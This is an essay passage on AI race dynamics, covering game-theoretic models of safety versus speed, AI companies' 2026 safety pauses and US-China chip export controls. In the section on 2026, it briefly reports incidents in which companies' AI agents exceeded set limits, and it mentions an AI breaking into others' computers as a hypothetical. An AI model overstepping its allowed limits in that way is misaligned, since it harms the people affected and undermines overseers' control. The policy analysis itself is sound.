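Above all, nobody can measure the payoffs. When neither country is ahead, raising $C$ from 1.5 to 1.7 makes a mutual pause stable, yet no government could tell these values apart. The models are more useful for finding which beliefs would justify racing than for proving that a country should race.

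Even a correct value of $C$ would measure only the choosing state's own loss from a disaster, which may leave out losses to other countries or to people not yet born. Under the assumptions above, a government that puts its own loss at 1.2 times the value of winning would race against an equal rival. If it also counted everyone else's losses, and these together equaled its own, $C$ would be 2.4, and it would pause if its rival did.

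## Does racing make a shared disaster more likely?

Checking that a powerful AI system is safe takes engineers, chips and time that its developer could use to make it more capable. In a race, those checks also give a rival the chance to catch up. Racing therefore tends to make each release riskier. The size of the effect depends on how close the rivals are, how much each fears the other winning and what each knows about the other, and under some conditions a rival catching up makes the world safer.

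### Who pays for a disaster?

Even a country with no rivals would take too much risk if other countries bore part of the harm. Suppose another month of tests would cut the chance of a disaster from 5 percent to 4 percent. The disaster would do 1,000 units of harm to the world, including 100 to the country itself, and the delay would do 5 units of harm to the country. On average, the tests would prevent only 1 unit of harm to the country, so it would skip them, even though they would prevent 10 units worldwide, twice the harm from the delay.

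A race adds a second problem because it increases what a country loses by delaying. With a rival close behind, the country might lose 20 from a month's delay instead of 5. It would then skip the tests even if all the harm from a disaster fell on it. But the rival would gain much of that 20, so the world as a whole could still be better off if the country ran the tests.

Accidents in biology show how such harm can cross borders. The influenza epidemic of 1977–78 seems likely to have started in a research laboratory, as Emery-Xu, Park and Trager recount in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023). People fell ill in many countries that had nothing to do with the research.

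### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of the choice between speed and safety. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability $c$ and chooses a level of safety $s$, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. The team with the highest score, $c-s$, wins. Its AI then works with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1-s$.

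If the AI works, the winner receives 1 and every other team receives $1-e$, where $e$ is enmity. After a disaster, everyone receives 0. At $e=0$, a team doesn't mind who wins, and at $e=1$ it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) explains that at $e=0.4$, a team thinks a rival's success is 40 percent as bad as a disaster.

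Now take two teams that know each other's capability, and let $\Delta$ be the leader's advantage. If the leader chooses safety $s$, the laggard can overtake it only by choosing a safety level below $s-\Delta$. The laggard would then win, but its payoff would be just under $s-\Delta$. If it lets the leader win, it receives $(1-e)s$. It therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

$$(1-e)s \ge s-\Delta, \qquad\text{which means}\qquad s \le \frac{\Delta}{e}$$

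The leader wants its AI to be as safe as possible without losing the race, so it chooses a safety level of $\Delta/e$, capped at 1.

| Leader's advantage ($\Delta$) | Safety at $e=1$ | Safety at $e=0.4$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |

With an advantage of 0.2 and enmity of 0.4, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5. The laggard would receive 0.3 by letting the leader win and slightly less by overtaking, so it stays behind. If the leader chose 0.6, the laggard would receive 0.36 by staying behind and could get nearly 0.4 by overtaking, so it would overtake.

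The leader can't slow down, because the laggard keeps its own safety low enough to win if the leader does. Emery-Xu and colleagues calculate the laggard's choice as $(1-e)\Delta/e$, which is 0.3 in this example. The two teams' scores are then equal, and the leader wins only because ties go to the leader in the model.

The more capable team wins, as it would if both teams were careful, but the threat of being overtaken creates a 50 percent chance of disaster. On average, the leader receives 0.5 and the laggard 0.3, instead of the 1 and 0.6 they would receive with complete safety.

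These percentages are not forecasts, because nobody knows how much safety a real developer loses by releasing a system a month early. The model also assumes that a team with no precautions is certain to cause a disaster, and it leaves out people outside the race.

The formula does show why it helps to make losing less painful. Bova and colleagues studied a proposal under which AI companies promise to donate part of any enormous profits to good causes. If the winner gives away a share $\tau$ of its prize, and teams think donating the prize is $d$ times as bad as a disaster, enmity falls to

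$$e \times \frac{1-\tau}{1-\tau d}$$

Suppose $e$ is 1, the winner gives away half its prize and $d$ is 0.4. Enmity falls to 0.625, and a leader with an advantage of 0.2 raises its safety from 0.2 to 0.32. But the teams must believe that the winner will keep its promise to share, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a winner might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it. The promise would be even harder to enforce if the winner were a state.

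### Does it matter how many are racing?

To find the average risk, Armstrong and colleagues gave each of $n$ teams a random capability between 0 and $\mu$. A larger $\mu$ means that skill matters more and cutting corners matters less. If all the teams know one another's capabilities and $\mu$ is no greater than $e$, the average chance of disaster is

$$1-\frac{\mu}{e(n+1)}$$

When $\mu$ and $e$ are both 1, this is 67 percent for two teams, 83 percent for five and 91 percent for ten. Adding teams shrinks the average gap between the best two, which leaves the leader less room for safety.

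*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar result with a different model, in which firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, they put more of the total into speed, which raises the risk of doom from the AGI they build. Above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good.

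More competitors can make a race safer in one unusual case. If each team in the model by Armstrong and colleagues knows only its own capability, weak teams cut corners and strong ones don't need to. With five teams, at least one is likely to be strong, and it will probably win. When $e$ is 0.5 and $\mu$ is 5, the average risk of disaster is 3 percent with two teams and 1.3 percent with five. But when $\mu$ is 1, adding those three teams raises the risk from 56 to 72 percent. Splitting up developers would therefore be a poor general policy, especially since AI companies know something about one another's strength from published results.

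### Is it safer to know how far a rival has got?

A mistaken belief about a rival can speed up a race, as it did during the missile gap, when the United States built faster because it thought the Soviet Union was ahead. But *Racing to the Precipice* finds that better information does not always reduce the risk of disaster. The paper's formulas give these average chances of disaster for two teams.

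| Enmity and importance of skill | Teams know nobody's capability | Each knows only its own | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| $e=1$, $\mu=1$ | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| $e=1$, $\mu=2$ | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| $e=0.5$, $\mu=1$ | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Teams are safest when neither knows its own capability, because neither can tell whether cutting corners would change the result. Real developers usually have some idea of what they can do, so the other two columns of the table matter more. When both capabilities are known, teams cut safety sharply if they are close in capability, but have less reason to if they are far apart. Publishing capabilities reduces the risk in the last row of the table and increases it in the middle row.

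Emery-Xu and colleagues applied the model to two states and added luck. In their version, a state whose performance is ahead by $k$ wins with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-mk}}$$

where $e$ is the mathematical constant, about 2.72, and no longer stands for enmity. The number $m$ measures how decisive the race is. A performance lead of 0.2 gives a 55 percent chance of winning when $m$ is 1, 73 percent when it is 5 and 98 percent when it is 20. The original model is the extreme case in which the better performer always wins.

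Luck usually makes the race safer, because a state gains less by cutting corners if it might lose anyway. In the main example, where enmity is 0.9 and $\mu$ is 1.44, making capabilities public reduces the risk of disaster when $m$ is below 6 and increases it when $m$ is above 6. Luck matters less as $m$ rises, and at 6 a state with a performance lead of 0.2 wins 77 percent of the time. Sarah Kreps's case for a faster but more transparent race is therefore easier to accept early in a technology's development, when the winner is hard to predict, than near the end.

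Emery-Xu and colleagues also considered races in which both the winner's and the loser's tests are dangerous. Suppose neither state knows its capability and enmity is 0.9. If both states' precautions count equally towards avoiding a disaster, each state chooses 55 percent as much safety as it would if only the winner's precautions counted (unless both would have been completely safe in that case). They choose less because a state's caution slows only that state, while much of the benefit goes to its rival.

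In their model, a state that thinks a disaster would be worse chooses more safety, which gives its rival less reason to cut corners. In Tan's model, a worse disaster does not make a country more careful, because the country chooses only whether to go first, not how safe to make its technology. Warnings about the size of a disaster are therefore more useful while developers can still change their designs than just before a release.

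### Evidence from earlier races

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the effect of decisiveness with the first atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries still published important results on fission. By 1942, the American and British governments were much more confident that a bomb would work. The United States spent heavily on the project, which cost 0.4 percent of national output by 1944.

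The physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere, and he urged the government to delay so that his colleagues could do more calculations and tests. They showed that such a fire was very unlikely, but some of them worried until the first test in July 1945. Albert Einstein later said that if he had known Germany would fail to build a bomb, "I would have done nothing for the bomb." Fear of a rival clearly helped drive the project, but the project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was apparent that Germany would lose the war, so the race cannot explain all of those risks.

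"AI for National Security and Global Welfare" compares the space race with South Africa's nuclear programme to illustrate the effect of information. After the Soviet Union publicly launched its first satellite, the United States hurried its own into orbit within four months. South Africa kept its bomb programme secret, assembled its first weapon in 1979 and had built five more by 1990 without provoking a race. This fits the model, in which secrecy can be safer when rivals are close.

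The comparison is suggestive at best. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose the cases to illustrate their model, and the countries differed in much more than secrecy. South Africa, for example, had no neighbour that could easily have joined a nuclear race. Emery-Xu and colleagues also acknowledge that the space race probably carried less risk than many other technology races, so a faster launch is weak evidence that a country was willing to risk a catastrophe.

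### When the country behind gambles

A football team that is losing in the last minute may send its goalkeeper forward for a corner, which it would not do if the score were level. Leaving the goal empty makes it easier for the other side to score, but conceding another goal matters little to a team that is already losing.

Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe find a similar effect between states in *Safety Not Guaranteed*. In their model, states decide whether to use a new technology before they know how to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard isn't very capable, the laggard uses the risky technology only if it catches up with the leader, so its progress adds to the danger.

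If the rivals are very hostile and the laggard is fairly close behind, the laggard cuts corners on safety for a chance to get ahead. If it catches up by safer means, it no longer needs to gamble and the shared risk falls. In the two-team model above, by contrast, the leader takes the risk to stay in front, and a smaller gap always makes the race more dangerous.

A government that wants to slow a rival therefore needs to know how capable and how hostile that rival is. Holding back a weak or moderately hostile country could lower the risk of an accident, but doing the same to a capable and very hostile one could leave it more desperate and no safer. The argument that a lead gives a country time to work on safety holds only if the country behind doesn't take dangerous risks during that time.

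### Safer technology can invite more risk

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe also warn that safety research can offset some of its own benefit by making states more willing to use dangerous technology. Suppose a state would gain 10 by using a new AI system and lose 200 in a disaster. If the risk of disaster is 10 percent, the expected loss is 20, so the state does not use the system. If researchers then cut the risk to 4 percent, the expected loss falls to 8 and the state uses it. The system is now safer, but because the state uses it, the chance that it causes a disaster has risen from zero to 4 percent.

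People may take more risks when safety improves, which is called risk compensation. A climber with a better rope, for example, may try a harder route. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, a post introducing a related model by Trager, Bova and colleagues, describes a safety breakthrough that leaves the AI systems companies deploy just as risky as before.

The effect of safety research depends on what states were already doing. If the system were worth 30, the state would have used it even at a 10 percent risk, and the same research would have cut the actual risk to 4 percent. *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that risk compensation weakens or reverses safety improvements when competitors are not yet using the riskiest technologies. Safety research is therefore most clearly useful for systems that developers would deploy anyway.

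A higher risk of disaster does not always make the world worse off. In the first example, the state gains 2 on average, even after allowing for the possible disaster. But if other countries would also lose 200 in a disaster, their expected loss would be 8, and the research would leave the world as a whole worse off by 6.

### When speed is worth the risk

Slowing the race can also do harm by delaying benefits. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) tried to find out when this harm outweighs the danger of racing. They used evolutionary game theory, in which players tend to copy others who are doing well rather than calculate the best strategy.

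A player who follows safety rules moves at speed 1. One who ignores them moves at a higher speed $s$ but has a probability $p$ of a setback that wipes out its gains. In a short race for a very large prize, other costs and benefits hardly affect the result.

Suppose unsafe work is one and a half times as fast as safe work. In the table, the prize's value depends on how soon a player can win it, and winning alone at the safe speed is worth 1. Two players who finish together share the prize.

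| Setback risk ($p$) | Each player's score if both are safe | Each player's score if both are unsafe | Safe player's average score | Unsafe player's average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.9 |
| 60% | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| 90% | 0.5 | 0.075 | 0.25 | 0.11 |

The averages assume that a player is equally likely to meet a safe or an unsafe opponent. At a 60 percent risk, both players would be better off if both were safe, but an unsafe player does better on average, so others copy it and unsafe work spreads. Han and colleagues call this the dilemma zone, and here regulation helps. It runs from

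$$p=1-\frac{1}{s} \qquad\text{to}\qquad p=1-\frac{1}{3s}$$

which is from 33 to 78 percent when $s$ is 1.5. Above 78 percent, players avoid unsafe work without being told to, so regulation adds little. Below 33 percent, everyone does better if everyone hurries, and a rule that forces them to slow down reduces welfare. If the race is long and the prize far off, players usually choose safety anyway, and in some conditions society would gain if they took more risks.

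However, "everyone" here means the players. In the basic model, a setback harms only the player who caused it. Han and colleagues found that their conclusions also held when other players shared the harm, but that still leaves out people outside the race. At a 20 percent risk, the two players together gain 0.2 by hurrying, and a modest loss to outsiders could cancel that gain. The model supports rules that depend on the size of the risk, but it does not show that a 20 percent chance of a worldwide disaster would be acceptable.

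### What people do when they race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested a similar race on 338 people recruited online. Each played a company competing with one other. In every round, players chose either Safe, which moved them forward 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward 1.5. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player in front at the end won a prize, but a winner who had chosen Unsafe could lose everything. The chance of that loss grew with the share of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

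The main predictions failed. People facing a maximum risk of 90 percent chose Unsafe about as often as those facing 60 percent, and their general willingness to take risks did not predict their choices. In the exploratory analysis that followed, the clearest pattern was that people tended to copy an unsafe opponent. When the players were level and a participant had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe rather than Safe.

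The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. After both players chose Safe, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. After a player chose Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimates suggest that a larger lead slightly increased the odds of choosing Unsafe again.

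Fernández Domingos and Han say these patterns came from exploratory analysis and do not prove cause and effect. Every group also had a competitor, so the experiment can't show how people would have behaved without one. Unsafe paid more in every round, apart from the prize, so some people may have chosen it for the money rather than to win. Because a setback hurt only the player responsible, the experiment did not test whether people would endanger others.

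Role-playing games are richer but harder to measure. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game in which people play governments and AI companies to explore possible futures. Facilitators reported that races were destabilising and that cooperation between countries was crucial for avoiding catastrophe. Players often negotiated international agreements, but these ran into difficulties. Unexpected crises could also change the course of a game.

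These observations can reveal problems that an equation leaves out, such as a theft that wipes out a lead. We can't use them to estimate how likely a disaster is, because the designers decided how dangerous AI would be in the game. Players may also take risks that they would avoid if real lives were at stake.

### What AI companies did in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic revised its policy on dangerous capabilities. Under the old policy, the company had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This closely resembles the two-team model, in which a leader with a small advantage can take few safety precautions without losing its lead.

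Yet both Anthropic and its rival OpenAI stopped some of their work later in the year, after incidents where their AI agents exceeded set limits. OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic suspended its outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). In late September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models and would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

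These pauses count against the simplest view of a race, in which competition keeps anyone from stopping. OpenAI's September pause came in the same week that Anthropic launched a new model, so OpenAI gave up time while a close rival moved ahead. OpenAI also shelved a model release planned for October, according to a Reuters report based on *The Wall Street Journal*.

But the pauses were partial, and they came after something had gone wrong. OpenAI began to release its most capable model on 3 September, less than a week after restarting its largest training run. The companies also had their own reasons to pause. A company whose AI breaks into someone else's computers may face lawsuits, investigations and angry customers, so it suffers much of the damage itself. It has less reason to pause over a risk that falls mainly on strangers or future generations.

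The policy change and the pauses are therefore compatible. Competition made Anthropic less willing to promise in advance that it would stop, but it did not prevent either company from reacting to visible trouble. The advance promise would have mattered more for a disaster that gives no warning.

### What companies can tell us about states

The companies' behaviour shows that developers see a conflict between safety and keeping up with competitors, and that at least some work on advanced AI can stop quickly. It is much weaker evidence about whether two rival governments would stop, because nobody can make them slow down together the way a government can with its own companies.

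Governments may also see higher stakes in a race than companies do. A company that falls behind may lose customers or even go bankrupt, but its employees can find other jobs. A government may believe that falling behind would put its country under a rival's control. In the two-team model's terms, enmity may be much higher between governments than between companies, in which case a government might accept a risk that a company would refuse.

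On the other hand, a state has more to lose from an accident than a company does. Suppose a company is worth $1 trillion and a disaster would do $10 trillion of damage to its country. The company can't lose more than it is worth, so an extra 1 percent risk costs its owners at most $10 billion on average. The same risk costs the country $100 billion. A government that took this seriously would demand more caution than its companies would choose, unless it feared a foreign rival enough to let them hurry.

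## Are the United States and China in such a race?

The United States and China are both developing AI quickly, but each could be doing so for reasons other than competition with the other. If they are racing, we would expect each government to cite the other as a reason for its policy, change its policy after the other acts, and develop AI faster than commercial incentives alone would lead it to.

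None of these tests is enough by itself. A government may name a foreign rival to win support for something it wanted anyway, or react to the rival in a trade dispute that has little to do with AI. Nobody can observe how fast companies would have moved without the rivalry, so the third test involves some guesswork.

### What each government says it wants

The American government says it is racing. Its AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025 as *Winning the Race*, opens by describing a race for global dominance in AI and compares it to the space race. The plan calls for fewer regulations, faster permits for data centres and more exports of American AI to allies. It also calls for stricter enforcement of chip controls and resistance to Chinese influence in international bodies.

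The Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Pentagon, followed with a strategy memo in January 2026. The memo says "This transformation is a race" and that the military must build on its lead over "our adversaries", as quoted in GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. It sets up seven "Pace-Setting Projects", requires wider access to military data and expands the department's computing power, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). It also sets a goal of putting new commercial models into military use within 30 days of their public release, and treats moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfect alignment.

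The memo cites an order in which President Trump presents American dominance in AI as a way to promote "human flourishing" as well as national security. This assumes that what helps America's lead also helps people everywhere, which is the point in dispute.

China's documents are less direct. Its 2017 plan aimed for China to lead the world in AI by 2030, and Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* dates American fears of losing a race to the plan's publication. The plan called AI a new focus of international competition and said developed countries were treating it as important to their security. But much of it was about industry, including a target for a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan by 2030.

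China's main current AI policy, "AI Plus", dates from August 2025 and aims for more than 70 percent adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. China can meet these targets whether its rivals are ahead or behind. By contrast, the Communist Party's October 2025 proposals for the next five-year plan called for extraordinary measures to achieve breakthroughs in chips and other key technologies, which would make China less dependent on foreign suppliers.

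### How leaders used the rivalry in September 2026

In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic called for slower AI development, and several American politicians responded by pointing to China. CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* reports that a group of Democrats asked House Speaker Mike Johnson to delay a recess so Congress could pass AI safeguards. Johnson replied that if Congress rushed rules into law, the United States "will lose the race to China". Senator Ted Cruz said that if there were going to be killer robots, he would "rather they be American killer robots than Chinese killer robots". Trump called the warnings about AI a "sick conspiracy" and said that only China was happy about it.

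Johnson's argument assumes that rules would slow America more than China's own rules slow China. But the Chinese government reviews AI models before their public release, according to an opinion article in The Cipher Brief. These reviews show that a country can check models in advance and still worry its rival, although they don't show that Chinese models are safer, since they are partly political censorship. Cruz compared American killer robots with Chinese ones and left out the possibility that neither country would have any, much as Nicholson did with his railway.

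China's leaders have been more willing to talk about the danger. President Xi Jinping warned in June of a "loss of control" of AI, and in July he called on countries to work together to keep it under human control. But his government has rejected calls to slow down. Leia Wang, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, told CBS News that Beijing sees the idea as an American effort "to assert its technological dominance".

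Beijing had some grounds for thinking so. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's head, had argued that democracies should keep their lead over autocracies "as large as possible" so that they could slow down safely. China's Foreign Ministry replied that "narratives of threat" only disrupted the global governance of AI. A slowdown on Amodei's terms looks to the country that is behind like a promise to stay behind. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, too, it takes fear of a worse disaster to make the laggard pause than to make the frontrunner pause.

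Politicians do not always say what they believe, especially before an election. Wang thinks the American government does see AI as risky but puts competition first when it thinks about China. Its public statements still matter because Chinese officials have to plan for a rival that says it won't slow down.

### The first chip controls

Both governments publish rules on the chip trade, so chips are the best place to look for action and reaction. Training an advanced AI model takes thousands of specialised chips. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the leading ones, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan.

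On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security restricted sales to China of the most advanced chips and the equipment for making them. The purpose was to keep China from acquiring items that could help modernise its military, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. The bureau was responding both to what China had already done and to what it might do with the chips.

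The first limit depended partly on how quickly a chip could exchange data with other chips, so Nvidia designed versions with slower connections for its Chinese customers. In October 2023 the bureau replaced that measure with performance density, which compares a chip's computing power with its size. It also extended the licence requirement to exports to 43 countries, because buyers could route chips through them to China.

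Capacity Media's *US tightens chip export controls to China hitting manufacturing equipment* reported that in December 2024 the bureau extended its export controls to 24 more types of chipmaking equipment, three software tools and the fast memory that AI chips need. The bureau also restricted sales to about 140 more organisations. Gina Raimondo, then the commerce secretary, said the aim was to "impair" China's ability to produce, on its own, advanced technologies that threatened American security.

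China responded the next day by banning exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, minerals used in electronics and weapons. A ban this quick and direct is hard to explain by anything except the American rule. China later suspended the ban as part of a trade truce.

China's slower response was to develop its own chips. Its government had set up a national chip fund in 2014, eight years before the US export controls, and in May 2024 it added a third phase worth 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). Like Germany's navy laws, China's programme began before the moves it now seems to be a response to. The controls added private demand for Chinese chips. Until 2022, a company like Alibaba could buy a better chip from Nvidia and had little reason to share its government's wish for independence.

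*Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026), an essay in the Chinese state magazine Beijing Review, describes a technological security dilemma in which American restrictions strengthen China's efforts at self-reliance, and China's advances then persuade Washington that it needs more restrictions. The record since 2022 mostly fits that account, but it starts with the American controls and leaves out the 2014 fund.

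### What happened when Washington relaxed

In December 2025 Trump reversed part of the policy by saying Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers its H200, a powerful chip one generation behind its best. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions that followed in January. Nvidia could ship China no more than half as many chips as American customers bought, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test them. The chips also faced a 25 percent tariff as they passed through the country.

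Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied for the change, arguing that keeping American chipmakers out of China could help their Chinese competitors. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, said the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". On this reasoning, when Alibaba buys H200s, it spends money that would otherwise go to a Chinese chipmaker.

Beijing seems to have reasoned the same way and blocked most of the chips. About 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong in early November 2026 because the government had not approved large imports, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Several big internet companies had received about 10,000 each. The Information had reported earlier that total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000. Officials wanted companies to use the H200s for training and to prefer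 Chinese chips for inference (running a trained model).

Chinese companies wanted Nvidia's H200 chips. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, roughly three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent also ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia card that American rules allow, worth over $35 billion at list prices.

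Beijing continued its drive for independence even after Washington eased its chip restrictions in January. China may want to lead in chips whatever the United States does, or it may not have expected the easing to last. The United States still banned sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips and kept its limits on chipmaking equipment. A company that built its data centres around Nvidia's H200 chips would have depended on a permission that the current president or a later one could withdraw.

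In November, Nvidia stopped shipping H200s and related chips to China, after selling $2.4 billion of them there in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The company gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* put those sales at only about 2 percent of Nvidia's revenue, so the company could afford to lose them. Chinese officials who had argued against relying on the chips could now cite the halt as evidence that they were right.

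### The tightening of November 2026

Chinese companies could also use American chips by renting them in data centres abroad. The earlier controls applied mainly to shipping chips. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the bureau had told companies its rules did not cover renting out computing power, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology.

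The bureau changed this with a new rule released on 16 November 2026. Advanced chips now need an American licence if they are going to a data centre anywhere in the world that will give large amounts of computing power to a company with its headquarters or parent company in China. The rule also covers Macau and other places under American arms embargoes. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance". The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts this at about 750 H100 or H200 chips, so the 10,000 H200s that some Chinese companies imported would be about 13 times the threshold.

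The rule can also apply to chips that are already abroad. If a data centre in Malaysia starts renting its chips to a Chinese company on this scale, it needs a licence for the new use. Centres that were already doing so have 90 days to get one, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The rule exempts recommender systems, the software that suggests products or videos. It took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

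The rivalry also burdens countries outside it. Shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil now need licences because the US government thinks buyers there are more likely to pass chips on to China. American companies in those countries are exempt if the exporter reports the sales. A Brazilian company may therefore have to wait for a licence when an American competitor there does not.

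Chinese companies' use of foreign data centres helps explain the rule, but so does politics in Washington. *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) says the Commerce Department was trying to show it was tough after reports that it had ignored smuggling. Huang had also resigned days earlier in a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. WilmerHale takes that unusual wording as a sign of a split within the government.

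In Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*, the Chinese scholar Chen Hong likewise blames domestic pressure and a power struggle between departments. Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper and has an interest in making American policy look petty, but its expert and an American law firm broadly agree on this point.

The bureau's announcement calls these "super intelligence" chips, although companies also use them to run ordinary chatbots. Chinese officials could read the wording as a sign that Washington now treats all advanced computing as part of a contest over superintelligence. The term may also be just a new name for AI.

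Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reported that China's Foreign Ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion". According to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), the Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, but also asked for talks. The strongest measure available was the mineral ban, whose suspension was due to expire later in November. In NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero advised Beijing not to bring back its controls on rare earths, another group of minerals, because this would destroy the trade truce. She thought it should rely on Trump, whom Xi met in Shenzhen that week, to stop the escalation. If China takes that advice, it will have chosen not to retaliate because doing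 so would do it too much harm, which is one way an arms race can slow down.

### Did the controls slow China or make it more self-reliant?

Export controls can slow Chinese AI development and help Chinese chipmakers improve at the same time. Suppose a Chinese company wants 100 American chips a year, and controls cut its supply to 20. It buys 80 Chinese chips that are half as good, so it has the equivalent of 60 American chips and trains its models more slowly. But the Chinese chipmaker can spend the money from those 80 extra sales on a better design. If next year's Chinese chip is 90 percent as good as the American one, the same purchases will give the company the equivalent of 92 American chips.

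This is why the limits on equipment matter. If the chipmaker can't get the machines it needs and makes 30 chips instead of 80, the company has the equivalent of 35 in the first year. The chipmaker also earns less money to spend on improvements. A ban on chips alone gives Chinese chipmakers customers, and adding a ban on equipment makes it harder for them to serve those customers.

There is good evidence that the controls have slowed Chinese companies. Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that its problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Chinese companies pay three times the old price for H200 servers and rent chips in other countries, which they would not do if Chinese chips served them equally well. CNA says the H200 has capabilities that Chinese chips cannot yet match. But Beijing's import limits and rising demand also raised prices, so we can't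 attribute the whole increase to the US controls.

The evidence for faster self-reliance is mostly about intentions. Beijing has steered companies towards Chinese chips for inference, which gives its chipmakers a protected market. It might have done this without the controls, but persuading companies to accept worse chips would have been harder. We lack a reliable measure of how much better Chinese chips have become because of the controls.

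Chinese models are also not far behind, despite slower access to chips. The Cipher Brief puts the gap at the frontier at two to three months, compared with an earlier assumption of more than a year, and concludes that the chip controls are losing their effect. The small gap doesn't establish this, because Chinese models might have been level or ahead without the controls. Training one good model also takes fewer chips than serving hundreds of millions of users, so a shortage could limit the spread of Chinese AI more than the quality of its best models.

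The controls have probably given the United States some extra time, but also given China a stronger reason to do without American chips. Whether they were worthwhile depends on whether Chinese chipmakers can get around the limits on equipment before the extra time stops being useful.

### Public money and private money

Private spending on AI is far larger than the military spending that governments disclose. According to The Cipher Brief, American technology companies have committed more than $500 billion a year for 2025 to 2027. That is at least 37 times the $13.4 billion for AI and autonomy in the 2026 American defence budget. Nvidia's data-centre revenue in a single quarter was $107.6 billion, about eight times the Pentagon's figure for the whole year.

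The Pentagon's AI budget request has risen, but the size of the increase is unclear. Transformer puts the request at roughly $800 million in 2021 and $1.8 billion in 2024. Most of the later $13.4 billion request was for unmanned aircraft, so some of the apparent jump may come from counting drones as AI.

China publishes an annual defence total but no figure for military AI. In 2021, Georgetown University researchers estimated from Chinese purchasing records that the military was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, close to American budget requests at the time. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, a data company that was selling AI services to the Pentagon, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. He may have been measuring something else, and the purchasing records would have missed secret contracts.

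Neither the United States nor China publishes what its intelligence agencies spend on AI or what its classified programmes can do. Outsiders also don't know how much computing power Chinese companies provide to China's military.

Military interest in AI can be large even when the military budget for it is small. Companies spend billions to train a model, and an army can then use it for a fraction of the price. The Pentagon's plan to adopt new models within 30 days depends on this. A government could therefore gain substantial military power from commercial AI development that it didn't pay for, which gives its rival reason to watch that development as well as the military budget.

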